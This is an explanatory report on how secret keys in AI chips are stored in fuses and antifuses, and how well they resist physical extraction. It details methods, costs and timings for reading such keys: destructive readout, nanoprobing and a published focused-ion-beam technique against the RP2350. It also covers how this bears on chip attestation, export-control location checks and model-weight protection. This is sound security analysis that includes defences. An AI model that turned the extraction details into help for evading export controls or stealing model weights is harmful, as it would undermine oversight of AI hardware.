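# Physical tamper resistance of fused keys and hardware roots of trust in AI chips

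## What a fused key does in an AI chip

AI accelerators are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), on which companies train and run large AI models. Each of NVIDIA's current data-centre accelerators carries a secret number that the company writes permanently into the silicon at manufacture. The chip can use this number to prove over a network which chip it is and what firmware (its built-in control software) it runs. Anyone who copied the number could prove the same things without the chip. Physical tamper resistance is the degree to which a chip's construction stops someone who has the chip from copying the number.

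### Keys, signatures and certificates

A key is a long number that controls a cryptographic operation. In symmetric cryptography, the same key encrypts and decrypts, so everyone who uses it must keep it secret. Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys. The holder keeps the private key secret but can give the public key to anyone, because nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one.

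A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. In practice, software signs a hash of the message, which is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that changes greatly if even one bit of the message changes. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party or device. Its signer may hold a certificate from someone else, forming a chain that ends at a public key the checker already trusts, which for an AI chip is normally the manufacturer's.

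A valid signature shows that somebody used the private key. The checker has to infer who used it and where, and that inference is only as reliable as the assumption that the key exists in one place.

### Why the secret sits in the chip

A GPU's device identity key is a private key that lets a server verify which GPU it is talking to. A serial number would not be enough, because any computer can send one. The server sends a random number, the GPU signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature with the public key in the GPU's certificate. The random number is new each time, so a recording of an old answer will fail the check.

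The key must survive years without power, and the chip's owner must not be able to replace it. Manufacturers therefore keep it in one-time-programmable (OTP) memory, whose bits they set permanently, either by damaging a conducting link (an eFuse) or by breaking down an insulator (an antifuse). For example, NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, a guide to its small Jetson computers, explains that a fuse field holding 1 can later become 3 or 5 but never 4, because the lowest bit cannot return to zero.

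The factory is also the one place where the maker can vouch for the chip before anyone else has handled it. In *Caliptra*, CHIPS Alliance's open design for the security core of data-centre chips, factory equipment burns a random secret into the fuses. The chip computes a key pair from this secret and outputs only the public key, in a request for a certificate. According to the *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, a hardware security module (a hardened computer that guards keys) then checks the request and signs the certificate. The fuses therefore hold a seed rather than the private key itself, but anyone who recovers the seed can compute the key.

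Keys can also leak from the factory, and protection on the chip can't prevent that. Edward Snowden disclosed that the British intelligence agency GCHQ broke into the systems that the card maker Gemalto used to load keys, and got copies of the keys in millions of phone SIMs (Anderson, 2020, *Security Engineering*, "Tamper Resistance" chapter).

### From power-on to an accepted attestation

The first code to run when an AI chip powers on is stored in read-only memory built into its circuitry, so no update can alter it. This code loads the next piece of firmware, checks the manufacturer's signature on it, and runs it only if the signature is valid. That firmware then checks the next piece in the same way. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, requires the first stage of secure boot to be immutable and to authenticate the next stage.

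A valid signature is not enough to assure a remote party that firmware is safe, because an old version with a known flaw has one too. Each stage therefore also measures the next by computing and storing its hash. Caliptra also uses these measurements to derive keys. Its fixed code mixes the firmware's hash into the secret from which it derives the next key pair, and certifies that pair with the key one step above. Changed firmware therefore gets a different key pair and a certificate that records a different hash. The key that signs a statement about the running chip is several steps removed from the fuses, but its authority derives from the device identity key at the top of the chain.

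That signed statement is an attestation. The verifier, the remote party that receives it, accepts the chip if the certificates lead back to the manufacturer, the signature is valid and the measurements match a list of known good values. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the same structure in NVIDIA's GPUs: a hardware root of trust on the chip, which nothing else checks, guarantees the first layer of software, and each layer guarantees the next. If someone copied the identity key and signed with it on an ordinary server in another country, the verifier would see the same valid certificate chain.

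Three uses depend on this exchange. The simplest is to confirm that a GPU is genuine and correctly configured. NVIDIA runs a remote attestation service that acts as the verifier. Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring service for data-centre GPUs, uses the attestation service to check Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs daily or on demand.

In location verification, servers at known places send challenges to a chip and time its signed replies, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from each server. The signature ties the reply to one chip. Without it, an owner could move the GPU and leave a decoy to answer, as Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*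 (2026) reports a rudimentary prototype on NVIDIA's H100. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the identity and location of their chips with Fleet Intelligence, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Days later Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act, which would mandate location verification for exported AI chips, to the annual defence bill.

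The remaining use is protecting AI models. A company may encrypt a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, before sending them to someone else's data centre. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a scheme that releases the decryption key only after the GPU and the processor beside it have passed attestation.

### Secrecy and integrity

Some of the data in a chip's fuses does not need to be secret. On NVIDIA's Jetson computers, one 64-byte fuse field holds the hash of a public key, which the boot code uses to check firmware. Anyone may read the hash, because knowing it does not help an attacker forge a signature. The matching private key stays with the company that signs the firmware and never enters the chip. The hash does need integrity, meaning that nobody must be able to change it or make the chip ignore it. Another field holds a 32-byte symmetric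 key that the chip uses to decrypt its boot software. This key must also be kept secret, because anyone who reads it can decrypt the software too.

OTP memory provides integrity with almost no added protection, because attackers who want to substitute their own hash can only turn zeros into ones. A 512-bit hash has around 256 ones, and the replacement would need ones in all the same positions, which happens by chance about once in 2²⁵⁶ tries. Attacking the comparison with the hash is more promising. A glitch, which is a well-timed disturbance of the chip's voltage or clock, can make a processor skip the instruction that rejects a bad signature. In the threat table that CHIPS Alliance publishes for Caliptra, the keys that authenticate firmware require only integrity, and the listed attack is glitching. The device secret also requires confidentiality, and the attacks listed for it include physical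 analysis of the fuses.

If anything, permanence makes a fused key harder to keep secret, because the bits remain there for an attacker to read in a chip that may be years old, switched off or broken. Stealing the key also has longer-lasting consequences than a glitch, which works on one chip and often has to be repeated at the next power-on. A copied identity key works for as long as verifiers accept it. Caliptra's identity certificate is non-renewable and expires in the last second of the year 9999. A vendor can revoke it earlier, but somebody has to notice the theft first.

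The keys that sign firmware are easier to replace. NVIDIA's newer *Secure Boot* guide, for the Jetson Thor series, describes a fused hash that covers sixteen public keys, fifteen of them revocable. If a signing key leaks from the company, the company can switch to the next one.

### One chip's key or a whole product line's

The damage from a leak depends on how many chips share the key. Anderson notes that pay-television cards often shared one secret key, so breaking a single card let pirates produce counterfeits in quantity, while breaking a bank card gives access to only one account.

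The device identity key of an AI chip is unique to that chip, like the key in a bank card. An attacker who extracts it can impersonate only that chip, and the manufacturer can revoke its certificate without affecting the others. Keys that decrypt firmware are more often shared, like the key in a television card, because a company that ships the same encrypted software to every customer has to put the same key into every unit. An attacker who reads the key out of one unit can then decrypt the software of all of them, and the company cannot rewrite the fuses of units it has already sold. On Jetson, NVIDIA allows the symmetric key only in combination with signature checks, so someone who has the key can read the boot software and search it for flaws but cannot install a replacement.

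### Kinds of physical attack

Engineers classify physical attacks by how far they go into the chip. In a non-invasive attack, the attacker leaves the package closed and measures power consumption, timing or radio emissions, or disturbs the power supply from outside. In a semi-invasive attack, the attacker opens the package but leaves intact the passivation layer, the thin glass coat over the circuit. A laser can still sense or switch transistors without electrical contact, because light passes through the coat and infrared light passes through the silicon from behind. In an invasive attack, the attacker breaks through the passivation layer to put needles on the wires, cut and rebuild connections with a focused ion beam, or take the chip apart layer by layer.

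Attacks also differ in whether they observe the chip or interfere with it, and *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (Shepherd, Markantonakis and colleagues, 2021) organises its survey around this distinction. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from what a working chip gives off. Fault injection pushes the chip outside its normal operating conditions until it produces an error the attacker can exploit. An attacker can do either with the package open or closed.

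Destructive readout recovers the key but destroys the chip. Fuses are vulnerable to it because an analyst who strips the layers above them can make their state visible. Anderson considers this attack typically of limited interest where every device has a different key, but that seems only partly right for AI chips. Someone who wants to smuggle a particular GPU gains little by destroying it. But a signing key still works without its chip, so if one accepted attestation is enough to obtain the key to a valuable model, an attacker may be willing to destroy a GPU to extract its signing key.

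Tamper resistance means that the key is hard to extract, and tamper evidence means that extraction leaves traces an inspector would notice. Tamper response is an automatic reaction to an attack, usually erasing the keys. Some mechanical cipher machines cleared their settings when anyone opened the case, and the hardware security modules in banks keep their keys in powered memory that is wiped if someone breaches the enclosure. Neither tamper evidence nor tamper response suits a bare chip with a fused key, because a remote verifier never inspects the chip and the chip cannot react to an attack while it has no power.

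### The owner as attacker

An AI chip often has to be secured against its lawful owner, whereas computer security usually protects a machine's owner from other people. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe NVIDIA's trusted execution environment, the protected mode in which a GPU handles confidential work, as a way to keep users' data from the people who own and operate the system. With export controls, the worry is a buyer who acquired the chips legally and wants to move them to a prohibited destination.

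Anderson gives pay television and printer cartridges as examples of products whose business model makes customers the enemy. He also explains that some weak products survive because their owners gain little by breaking them. A person who breaks into their own SIM card, for example, can only charge calls to their own account, but the owner of an AI chip may have far more to gain.

An attacker who owns the chip also has no guard to evade and no deadline. The owner can destroy several chips while learning where the secrets are stored, then use the same method on the target. According to Anderson, almost none of the real attacks on smartcards used inside information, and most began with a card bought at retail. Focused ion beam instruments rent for about $100 an hour, though people skilled in using them are scarcer. Accelerators cost much more to practice on than smartcards, but an operator with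 thousands of them will have failed units to use.

If a device secret is stolen, Caliptra lets a new owner burn fresh random bits into spare fuses. This changes the next key down the chain and shuts out anyone who copied the original secret earlier. It protects an honest buyer but doesn't help a verifier who distrusts the buyer.

Most published threat models do not cover an owner with a laboratory. Shepherd and colleagues note that the minimum standard for trusted execution environments in phones includes the end-user as an attacker, but only one who downloads tools and has no special equipment, while smartcard evaluators assume an attacker with oscilloscopes and chemical workbenches. CHIPS Alliance puts attacks that open the package out of scope for Caliptra, although its threat table recommends shielding the fuses against them. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks"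 for NVIDIA's GPUs. A manufacturer can still build in defences that it does not promise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well the H100's private key is secured.

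## How one-time-programmable memory stores a bit, and the trace it leaves

A fused bit is permanent damage to a tiny part of the chip, so anyone who can see the damage, or measure its effect on an electric current, can read the bit. The oldest kinds of damage are visible under an ordinary microscope. The newest is a break through an insulator about a nanometre thick, so small that much of the chip industry believed for about two decades that nobody could read it.

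### Where the bits sit and what can see them

A chip is built in layers, with the transistors at the bottom, in the surface of the silicon. Each transistor has a gate, the electrode that switches it on and off. A very thin insulator called the gate dielectric separates the gate from the silicon below. For many years, manufacturers made gates from polysilicon (silicon made of many small crystals) topped with silicide, a compound of silicon and metal that conducts better than polysilicon. Above the transistors are several layers of metal wiring, joined by vertical plugs called vias. To see a lower layer, an analyst has to remove the layers above it.

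An optical microscope can't show details much smaller than the wavelength of light, which is a few hundred nanometres. A scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps a beam of electrons over a surface and resolves details of 1 to 20 nm, depending on the instrument and its settings. A transmission electron microscope (TEM) sends electrons through a very thin slice and can show much finer detail, but someone first has to cut the slice from exactly the right place. The table compares the main storage elements and largely follows the survey in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025), by Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues at the security company IOActive.

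| Storage element | What changes when a bit is written | Size of the change | What can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-cut link | A laser cuts a metal strip in the top layer | About a micrometre or more | Optical microscope, with every layer in place |
| Metal fuse | Current melts through a metal strip or via | A gap of about 700 nm in a 1970s chip, smaller in later ones | SEM, after removal of the layers above; optical microscope on some old chips |
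| Silicide fuse | Current drives the metal out of part of the link | Resistance rises from about 150 ohms to over 3 kilohms in one design | SEM, after removal of the layers above |
| Metal-dielectric antifuse | Voltage breaks through an insulator in the wiring layers | Well within the reach of an SEM on a 250 nm process | SEM, in cross-section |
| Amorphous-silicon antifuse | Voltage turns a path through the silicon into a conducting filament | A fairly large filament | SEM, in cross-section |
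| Gate-dielectric antifuse | Voltage breaks through a transistor's gate dielectric | A path through about 1 nm of insulator | TEM, in cross-section |

### Fuses

A factory cuts laser links while testing the finished wafer, before packaging the chips, because the laser has to reach the surface. The links take up a lot of space because they cannot shrink much below the laser's wavelength, typically 1.06 µm. They offer no secrecy because they are visible in the top layer.

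Like a household fuse, a metal fuse blows when too much current melts a thin conductor, which may be a strip of wiring or a single via. The chip can supply the current itself, so its maker can write bits after packaging. Newer metal fuses are smaller than those in 1970s memory chips and sit under more wiring, but the rupture is still large enough to see clearly in an SEM.

A silicide fuse can be programmed less violently. *Electrically Programmable Fuse (eFUSE) Using Electromigration in Silicides* (Kothandaraman, Iyer and Iyer, 2002), a paper by engineers at Infineon and IBM, introduced this type of fuse. It uses electromigration, a process that normally wears out a chip's wiring, in which a strong current pushes metal atoms along with the electrons. The engineers sent about 10 milliamps through a link 1.2 µm long for 200 microseconds, which heated it to around 850 °C. The cobalt in the silicide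 moved towards one end, leaving a region at the other end with practically none. The resistance rose from about 120 ohms to a few megohms.

The resistance of the later design in the table changed much less, from about 150 ohms to more than 3 kilohms, because the polysilicon under the silicide still conducts. In the 2002 fuse, the final resistance was higher than polysilicon alone would explain, and Kothandaraman and colleagues suspected that the current had also displaced the boron that makes the polysilicon conductive. The size of the resistance change matters to the circuit that reads the fuse, but hardly matters to an attacker with a microscope. Heavy metal atoms scatter more electrons than silicon does, so the region stripped of silicide stands out in an SEM image whatever its resistance.

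### Antifuses

To write an antifuse, the chip applies a high voltage across an insulator between two conductors, which breaks the insulator down and leaves a conducting path. The designs that Zonenberg and colleagues cite use between about 6 and 10.5 volts. The path's resistance depends on the current during writing. For an antifuse from the chip maker Actel, with an insulator less than 10 nm thick, EDACafe's *The Antifuse* gives an average of about 500 ohms after writing at 5 milliamps and perhaps 100 ohms after writing at 15 milliamps.

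Many early antifuses sat in the wiring, between the top of a via and the metal above it. Some used a thin layer of ordinary insulator. Others used amorphous silicon, whose atoms are disordered, and writing a bit crystallised a thread of it, which then conducted. Both types required extra manufacturing steps. The Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in FBI access that the US government proposed in 1993, used antifuses between its two lowest metal layers. According to *Tamper Resistance*, the government said the chip's protection would withstand a "very sophisticated, well funded adversary".

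Modern antifuses use the gate dielectric, the insulator already under every transistor's gate, so they need no extra manufacturing steps. Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller, made on TSMC's 40 nm process, uses an antifuse memory licensed from the chip-design supplier Synopsys. Each bit is a single modified transistor. Most of its gate lies over thick insulator and works as an ordinary switch, while one end lies over thin insulator, which is the antifuse. To write a 1, the chip grounds the silicon under the gate and applies a gate voltage high enough to rupture the thin insulator but too low to damage the thick insulator. To read the bit, the chip applies a lower gate voltage and checks whether current flows through the break to the wire that carries the bit out.

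These cells are also small. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues measured them at 0.25 square micrometres in *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025). The 65 nm IBM silicide-fuse cell described in *A compact eFUSE programmable array memory for SOI CMOS* (2007) took up 6.2 square micrometres, about 25 times as much.

### Why people thought antifuses were safe

Gate dielectrics had thinned to about 1 nm by 2001, at or below the resolution limit of the best SEMs. The break in the dielectric also leaves no mark on the surface. According to Rawlings in *Hardware Security Requirements for Embedded Encryption Key Storage*, it forms at a random spot within the cell, so even someone with a TEM has to cut the slice in the right place.

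Rawlings was the marketing director of Kilopass, which sold one-time-programmable memory. He showed pictures of cells holding a checkerboard of ones and zeros. They were taken in cross-section, from above and by voltage contrast, in which a beam charges parts of the chip and their brightness shows where the charge drains away. None of the pictures revealed the checkerboard. Kilopass (2004) had already announced that neither a microscope nor voltage contrast could detect the data. Synopsys, which bought Kilopass in 2018, advertised that the state of even a few bits was "virtually impossible to detect".

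Microsemi (2013), which had taken over Actel, made much the same claim for programmable chips with antifuses in the wiring. It said that written and unwritten antifuses differ by only several angstroms (tenths of a nanometre). That is hard to reconcile with the cross-sections of Actel's 250 nm antifuses, in which Zonenberg and colleagues say the breakdown is readily visible by SEM. Microsemi's better argument was the number of antifuses. One of its chips contained more than 50 million, fewer than 1.5% of them written, and an attacker who wanted to copy the customer's circuit had to find out which ones. But an attacker who wants a 256-bit key and knows where it is stored has to read only 256 cells.

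The belief also appeared outside sales material. Zonenberg and colleagues quote academic work from 2005 that credited antifuses with "an extremely high security level". They also know of a prominent security-testing firm whose policy was to assume that attackers could read flash memory, mask ROM and eFuses, but not antifuses.

Others disagreed early on. Virage Logic's *Reverse Engineering Techniques in CMOS Based Non-Volatile Memory (NVM)* (2009) accepted that the damage was too small for ordinary inspection, but argued that it could be enlarged by selective etching, which engineers already used to find accidental pinholes in gate insulators. Virage Logic also expected voltage contrast to work, because charge leaks away through a broken insulator but not an intact one. The company promoted a rival kind of memory, so it had as much reason to find weaknesses as Kilopass had to deny them. *Inspection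 Resistant Memory* (2012), an academic paper, assumed that an attacker could slice up an antifuse memory and see which bits had been written.

Zonenberg and colleagues have since shown that voltage contrast works on the Synopsys cells in the RP2350. The Kilopass cell of 2004 had a different design, so their result does not prove that Rawlings's pictures were misleading. But three pictures that show nothing are evidence only that those three attempts failed, which is weak support for a claim about every possible method. The early sceptics also had a physical reason to expect that another attempt would succeed.

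### What slicing and probing cost

Zonenberg and colleagues estimated that reading 800,000 antifuses would take a few dozen chips at most, because a focused ion beam can cut out one cell and ruin only a few of its neighbours. Earlier estimates made antifuses look safer than they were. In 2000 Brian DiPert argued in the trade magazine *EDN* that cross-sectioning one antifuse destroyed the whole chip, so reading 800,000 of them would take 800,000 chips.

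If cutting into a chip ruins some bits of a key that other chips share, an attacker can read those bits from another chip. A device identity key is unique to one chip, so the attacker would have to guess the missing bits, which is feasible if there are few of them. Thirty missing bits of a private key leave about a billion possibilities, and a computer can test each one against the chip's public key.

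Cross-sectioning was still expensive. It takes about a day to cut out a slice and image it in a TEM, and a commercial laboratory quoted Zonenberg and colleagues slightly more than $3,000 per specimen. At one slice per bit, a 256-bit key would cost about $768,000 and occupy one instrument for most of a year. Zonenberg and colleagues put the cost at "in excess of half a million dollars", assuming that the attacker already knows where the key is. Working out the layout of the memory would add to the cost. But a slice about 10 µm wide can include several neighbouring bits. If every slice contained four bits of the key, 64 slices would be enough and would cost about $192,000.

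These sums would deter somebody who wants to copy the firmware of a cheap gadget, but not a government that wants the weights of a leading AI model, if one key were enough to get them.

Nanoprobing is cheaper and does not require seeing the break. The analyst exposes the memory cells, touches their contacts with extremely fine needles and measures each cell's resistance. Zonenberg and colleagues argue that this must always work if the needles are precise enough, because the chip can read a bit only if a 1 and a 0 differ electrically. The method is slow because the analyst measures one bit at a time. That is practical for a key whose location is known, but the RP2350's memory has 98,304 bits, and an attacker who first has to find the key among them would need a faster method.

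Manufacturers cannot easily make the electrical difference smaller, because they need it to read the memory reliably. Balachandran (2025), writing for Synopsys in *Achieving Reliable and Secure SoC Designs with Advanced OTP IP*, explains that an incomplete break may conduct too little current and eventually resemble an unwritten cell, so the company's designers aim for a complete one. *Implementation and Analysis of Stable PUFs Using Gate Oxide Breakdown* (2018) describes a circuit that uses incomplete breaks as well. According to the paper, these are much harder to detect because the insulator looks almost new, though a very resourceful attacker could still detect them. Ordinary antifuse memory lacks this protection because it uses complete breaks for reliable reading.

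### How other memories compare

Mask ROM stores its bits in the layout of the chip, so the factory fixes them when it makes the wiring. An analyst can photograph the layer that holds the bits and use software to convert the image into data. Video-game enthusiasts routinely do this with free programs to preserve old games. Mask ROM also could not hold a device identity key, because every chip made from the same masks has the same contents.

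Flash memory stores a bit as electric charge on an isolated piece of conductor. It adds many manufacturing steps (eleven extra masks in one 90 nm process), which is one reason processors often omit it. Virage Logic considered flash safer than antifuses because a beam strong enough to read the charge may also change it, leaving the attacker only one attempt, whereas an antifuse can be measured repeatedly without changing. That advantage has since shrunk. *Tamper Resistance* reports that Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods worked out how to read flash with a scanning electron microscope in 2016, and that the 256 kilobytes in a typical security chip can now be recovered with perhaps half a dozen wrong bits.

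Fuses and antifuses hold a key without power, whereas battery-backed memory, the erasable kind used in banks' security modules, needs power for as long as the key has to last, including in storage and transit.

### What leading-edge chips use

As transistors shrank, manufacturers replaced the polysilicon gate with a metal one, which removed the layer used to make silicide fuses. *A Look at Metal eFuses* (Gibb, 2015) describes how Intel and TSMC switched to metal fuses. Gibb's company, TechInsights, which takes chips apart to see how they work, found metal fuses in an Intel processor made on a 32 nm process around 2009. Gibb notes that such fuses can be used to store cryptographic keys, among other uses.

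Antifuses have also moved to smaller processes. Attopsemi (2019), which sells a competing fuse, lists published antifuse designs from Intel at 32 nm, GlobalFoundries at 14 nm and TSMC at 10 nm, alongside an Intel metal fuse at 22 nm. Kilopass (2014) adapted its antifuse to TSMC's 16 nm process. TSMC reached 5 nm with a 16-kilobit memory (Chou, Li and colleagues, *A 16Kb Antifuse One-Time-Programmable Memory in 5nm High-K Metal-Gate FinFET CMOS*), and Synopsys offers an antifuse memory proven in silicon on the same process. None of these examples is at 3 nm, though Balachandran describes the Synopsys product as available for 7 nm and smaller processes.

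One cannot tell from a chip's manufacturing process what kind of memory holds its keys. Fuses are still possible at small sizes, since Attopsemi (2026) has validated its own on a 7 nm process. Balachandran lists AI among the markets for the Synopsys memory but does not name an accelerator that contains it. The word "fuses" in NVIDIA's boot guides does not settle the matter either, because engineers often use it for antifuses too, as EDACafe notes.

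An attacker who owns the chips can find out which type of memory they use by opening a failed one, since memory has a regular structure that is easy to recognise. If the bits are metal fuses, a scanning electron microscope (SEM) should be enough to read them once the layers above are removed. If they are antifuses, the attacker has to detect an electrical difference, which may be harder on a small process than at 40 nm. Balachandran explains that at advanced nodes, intact cells leak more current and written cells deliver much less than in earlier generations. The two states are therefore closer together, although the chip must still be able to tell them apart.

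## Reading an antifuse memory with a focused ion beam

In 2024 Zonenberg and colleagues found a way to image thousands of antifuses at a time and tell the written ones from the unwritten ones. They removed the wiring above the antifuse memory of Raspberry Pi's RP2350 and scanned the exposed cells with a focused ion beam. Written cells looked bright and unwritten cells looked dark. The method has a serious limit, because the cells come in pairs and a bright spot shows only that at least one cell in the pair holds a 1.

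### The chip and the contest

The RP2350 is a microcontroller, a small processor for gadgets, and one costs $1.10. It has no built-in firmware storage, so product makers put the firmware in a separate flash chip that anyone can remove and copy. To keep the firmware secret, they can encrypt it and write the decryption key into the RP2350's antifuses. At start-up, a small signed program reads the key, decrypts the firmware and can then lock the antifuses that hold the key until the next reset.

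When Raspberry Pi launched the chip in August 2024, it offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a 128-bit secret from the antifuse memory. Nobody managed it within the month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

Failure analysts already used voltage contrast to find pinholes in the insulators of memory chips, but nobody had published a readout of antifuses with it. Zonenberg and colleagues suspected that it would work but could not afford to make a test chip. They needed a cheap chip that anyone could buy without a confidentiality agreement, and it had to have a large antifuse memory that buyers could write themselves. The contest suited these needs, and they also expected a company that was paying people to attack its chip to cooperate if an attack worked.

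### The one-transistor cell

Each cell of the RP2350's memory is the modified transistor described in the previous section. A thin insulator under one end of its gate breaks when the chip writes a 1. A wire called a word line connects the gates along each row, and another called a bit line connects the other ends of the transistors down each column.

When the chip reads a cell, the word line switches the transistor on and supplies the read current. If the insulator has broken, current flows from the word line through the break and the transistor into the bit line, which rises to a high voltage. Otherwise the bit line stays low.

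The designers placed the cells back to back in pairs to save space. The two cells of a pair have separate word lines but share one metal contact to the bit line. A working chip can still read each cell separately because it raises only one of the two word lines at a time.

### Why an ion beam shows the bits

A scanning beam of charged particles knocks electrons out of the surface, and a detector counts them to form an image. Positively charged spots look dark because they pull many of the electrons back before they reach the detector, while spots near ground potential look bright because the electrons escape. In passive voltage contrast, the imaging beam is also the only source of charge. Contacts that can drain the charge stay bright, while isolated contacts charge up and darken.

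A focused ion beam consists of positive ions, usually gallium. As it scans the memory, positive charge builds up on the word lines and partly switches on the cell transistors. The beam also deposits charge on the contacts. At a written cell, this charge flows through the transistor and the broken insulator into the word line, and from there to ground, so the contact stays at a low voltage and looks bright. At an unwritten cell, the intact insulator blocks the charge, so the contact charges up and looks dark.

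An electron beam has the opposite effect on the transistors. It makes the word lines negative, which switches every transistor off, so all the contacts charge to about the same voltage whether or not the insulator behind the transistor has broken. Zonenberg and colleagues saw no difference between written and unwritten cells under a scanning electron microscope. A laboratory that tried voltage contrast only with electrons could easily have concluded that these cells were unreadable.

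The 1s looked bright, although the team had expected them to be dark because the bit line rises to a high voltage when the chip reads a written cell, and high voltages look dark. Their working hypothesis is that the beam raises the word lines only to about the voltage at which the transistors begin to conduct, a few hundred millivolts, and that any further charge leaks away through the circuits that drive the lines. The images fit this hypothesis, since the word line contacts looked only slightly darker than contacts tied to ground. The readout does not depend on the hypothesis, because the team could check which brightness meant 1 on chips whose contents they knew.

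Written cells vary somewhat in brightness because no two transistors or breaks are identical. The gap between written and unwritten cells was much larger, at more than 100 grey levels, so software could sort them automatically.

The chip is switched off throughout the attack, with much of its wiring removed, so its glitch detectors and the page locks that stop software from reading a key give no protection. Zonenberg and colleagues add that active shields, meshes of wire that detect someone cutting into a working chip, would hardly hinder the attack either.

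### From bright spots to data

Reading data from an image of the memory requires knowing which spot corresponds to which bit. The RP2350's memory has 4,096 rows of 24 bits, stored in 24 blocks that each hold one bit of every row. Some blocks are laid out as mirror images of others, and the order of the columns reverses every four bits.

To work out this map, the team wrote known patterns into blank chips and looked for them in the images. They gave each block different contents to tell the blocks apart, and used asymmetric patterns to reveal the mirroring. The work took two chips and about three days in the laboratory. The map is the same in every RP2350 and the team published it, so later attackers can skip this step.

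Zonenberg and colleagues also checked the method against data they had not written. Every RP2350 leaves the factory with calibration values and a serial number in its antifuses, and its owner can read these through software. They worked out which of 32 pairs of these bits contained at least one 1, and the ion-beam image matched for all 32 pairs.

In a larger test, the team read a block of 2,048 pairs in about an hour, not counting the initial preparation of the chip. At that rate, all 24 blocks would take about a day, which agrees with the team's own estimate for the full memory.

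A key takes less time to read, but its bits are spread across 16 blocks. Each 24-bit row normally holds 16 bits of data and eight check bits for correcting errors, so a 128-bit key fills eight rows, with eight of its bits in each block. The attacker has to read only a small part of every block.

### Time, money and the risk of failure

Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that reading one key takes a day of preparation and a few hours of beam time. An attacker who has practised on blank chips needs only one target chip. A skilled person starting from scratch would need one or two weeks to develop the method and work out the memory's layout.

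A focused ion beam instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy and tens of thousands a year to run, but an attacker can rent one. The University of Washington charges commercial users $200 an hour, plus $165 an hour for staff help. With that help, five hours would cost $1,825, and 24 hours, enough for the whole memory, would cost $8,760. In their conference talk, Zonenberg and colleagues mentioned "a few k$" of beam time. By the estimates in the previous section, slicing out the cells of a 256-bit key for a transmission electron microscope would cost about $192,000 to $768,000. The ion beam costs at most a twentieth as much, mainly because one image covers hundreds of cells.

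The attack can also fail. One of the team's early test chips lost its data when a preparation step ruptured every antifuse in the memory, turning all the bits to 1. Neither the team nor Raspberry Pi gives a figure for the risk, but the team now considers the risk of damage small, while Raspberry Pi, in its datasheet, rates the chance of destroying the chip without recovering the data as "moderate".

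A failed attempt matters little if other units hold the same key. Failure permanently destroys a device identity key, but an owner of thousands of GPUs who could use any of their keys would try another GPU.

### What the pairs hide

The two cells of a pair share a contact, and the beam switches on both transistors together. If either cell holds a 1, charge can escape and the contact looks bright, so the image shows the OR of the two bits. A dark contact means both bits are 0, but a bright one doesn't show whether the first cell, the second cell or both hold a 1.

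How much of a key leaks depends on what the neighbouring cells store. If they are empty, the OR of each pair is the key's own bit, and the image shows the whole key.

This is probably the usual case on the RP2350. The chip divides its memory into 64 pages of 64 rows and sets access permissions for each page. A designer who wants to lock one key is likely to give it its own page and leave the rest of the page blank. Each row in the first half of a page shares its contacts with the row 32 rows later, so a short key at the start of an otherwise blank page has only empty neighbours. The secret in Raspberry Pi's contest occupied eight rows of its page. The basic method would recover all of it unless somebody had also written to the rows that share contacts with those eight.

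If the neighbour is another secret key, much less leaks. Suppose that two random 256-bit keys lie side by side. Before the attack, the attacker faces 512 bits of uncertainty, meaning 2⁵¹² equally likely combinations. A quarter of the pairs, on average, are 0 and 0, and these look dark and give away both bits. The other three quarters look bright. Each bright pair has three equally likely possibilities, which amounts to log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits of uncertainty. The total that remains is

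256 × 0.75 × log₂ 3 ≈ 304 bits.

The image has revealed about 208 of the 512 bits.

An attacker may want only one of the two keys. In a bright pair, that key's bit is 1 in two of the three possible cases, which leaves about 0.918 bits of uncertainty. On average, three quarters of the pairs are bright, so a 256-bit key keeps 256 × 0.75 × 0.918, or about 176 bits, of uncertainty. If both keys are 128 bits long, each keeps about 88 bits.

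Zonenberg and colleagues suggest that even where the neighbouring cells are not blank, the readout may leave few enough possibilities for a computer to try them all. This is more plausible when the key is short or the neighbouring cells are mostly empty. It is too optimistic for two random 256-bit keys, because nobody can try 2¹⁷⁶ possibilities, and even 2⁸⁸ would be an enormous search.

How much the attacker learns also depends on whether they already know the neighbouring bits. The hash of a public key, for example, is not secret. If a 256-bit key is stored beside such a hash, the image shows the key's bit only where the hash has a 0. About half the hash's bits are 0, so the attacker would learn about 128 bits of the key.

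These figures cover only the key bits. The image also shows the memory's check bits, which would reveal somewhat more about the key because the chip computes them from it.

### Storing each bit beside its complement

The people who write the keys can exploit this limit by storing each bit of the key beside its opposite, so that every pair contains exactly one 1. Every spot in the image is then bright, whatever the key is, and the basic method reveals nothing. Zonenberg and colleagues call this chaffing. It takes twice as much memory but requires no change to the chip.

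The check bits need to be inverted too. If someone stored the complement of the key as an ordinary row, the chip would compute new check bits for it. Some of these might equal the key's own check bits, which would then be visible in the image. The team therefore recommends inverting all 24 bits of the row, even though the result may not be a valid error-correcting code and the chip then has to read it in its uncorrected mode.

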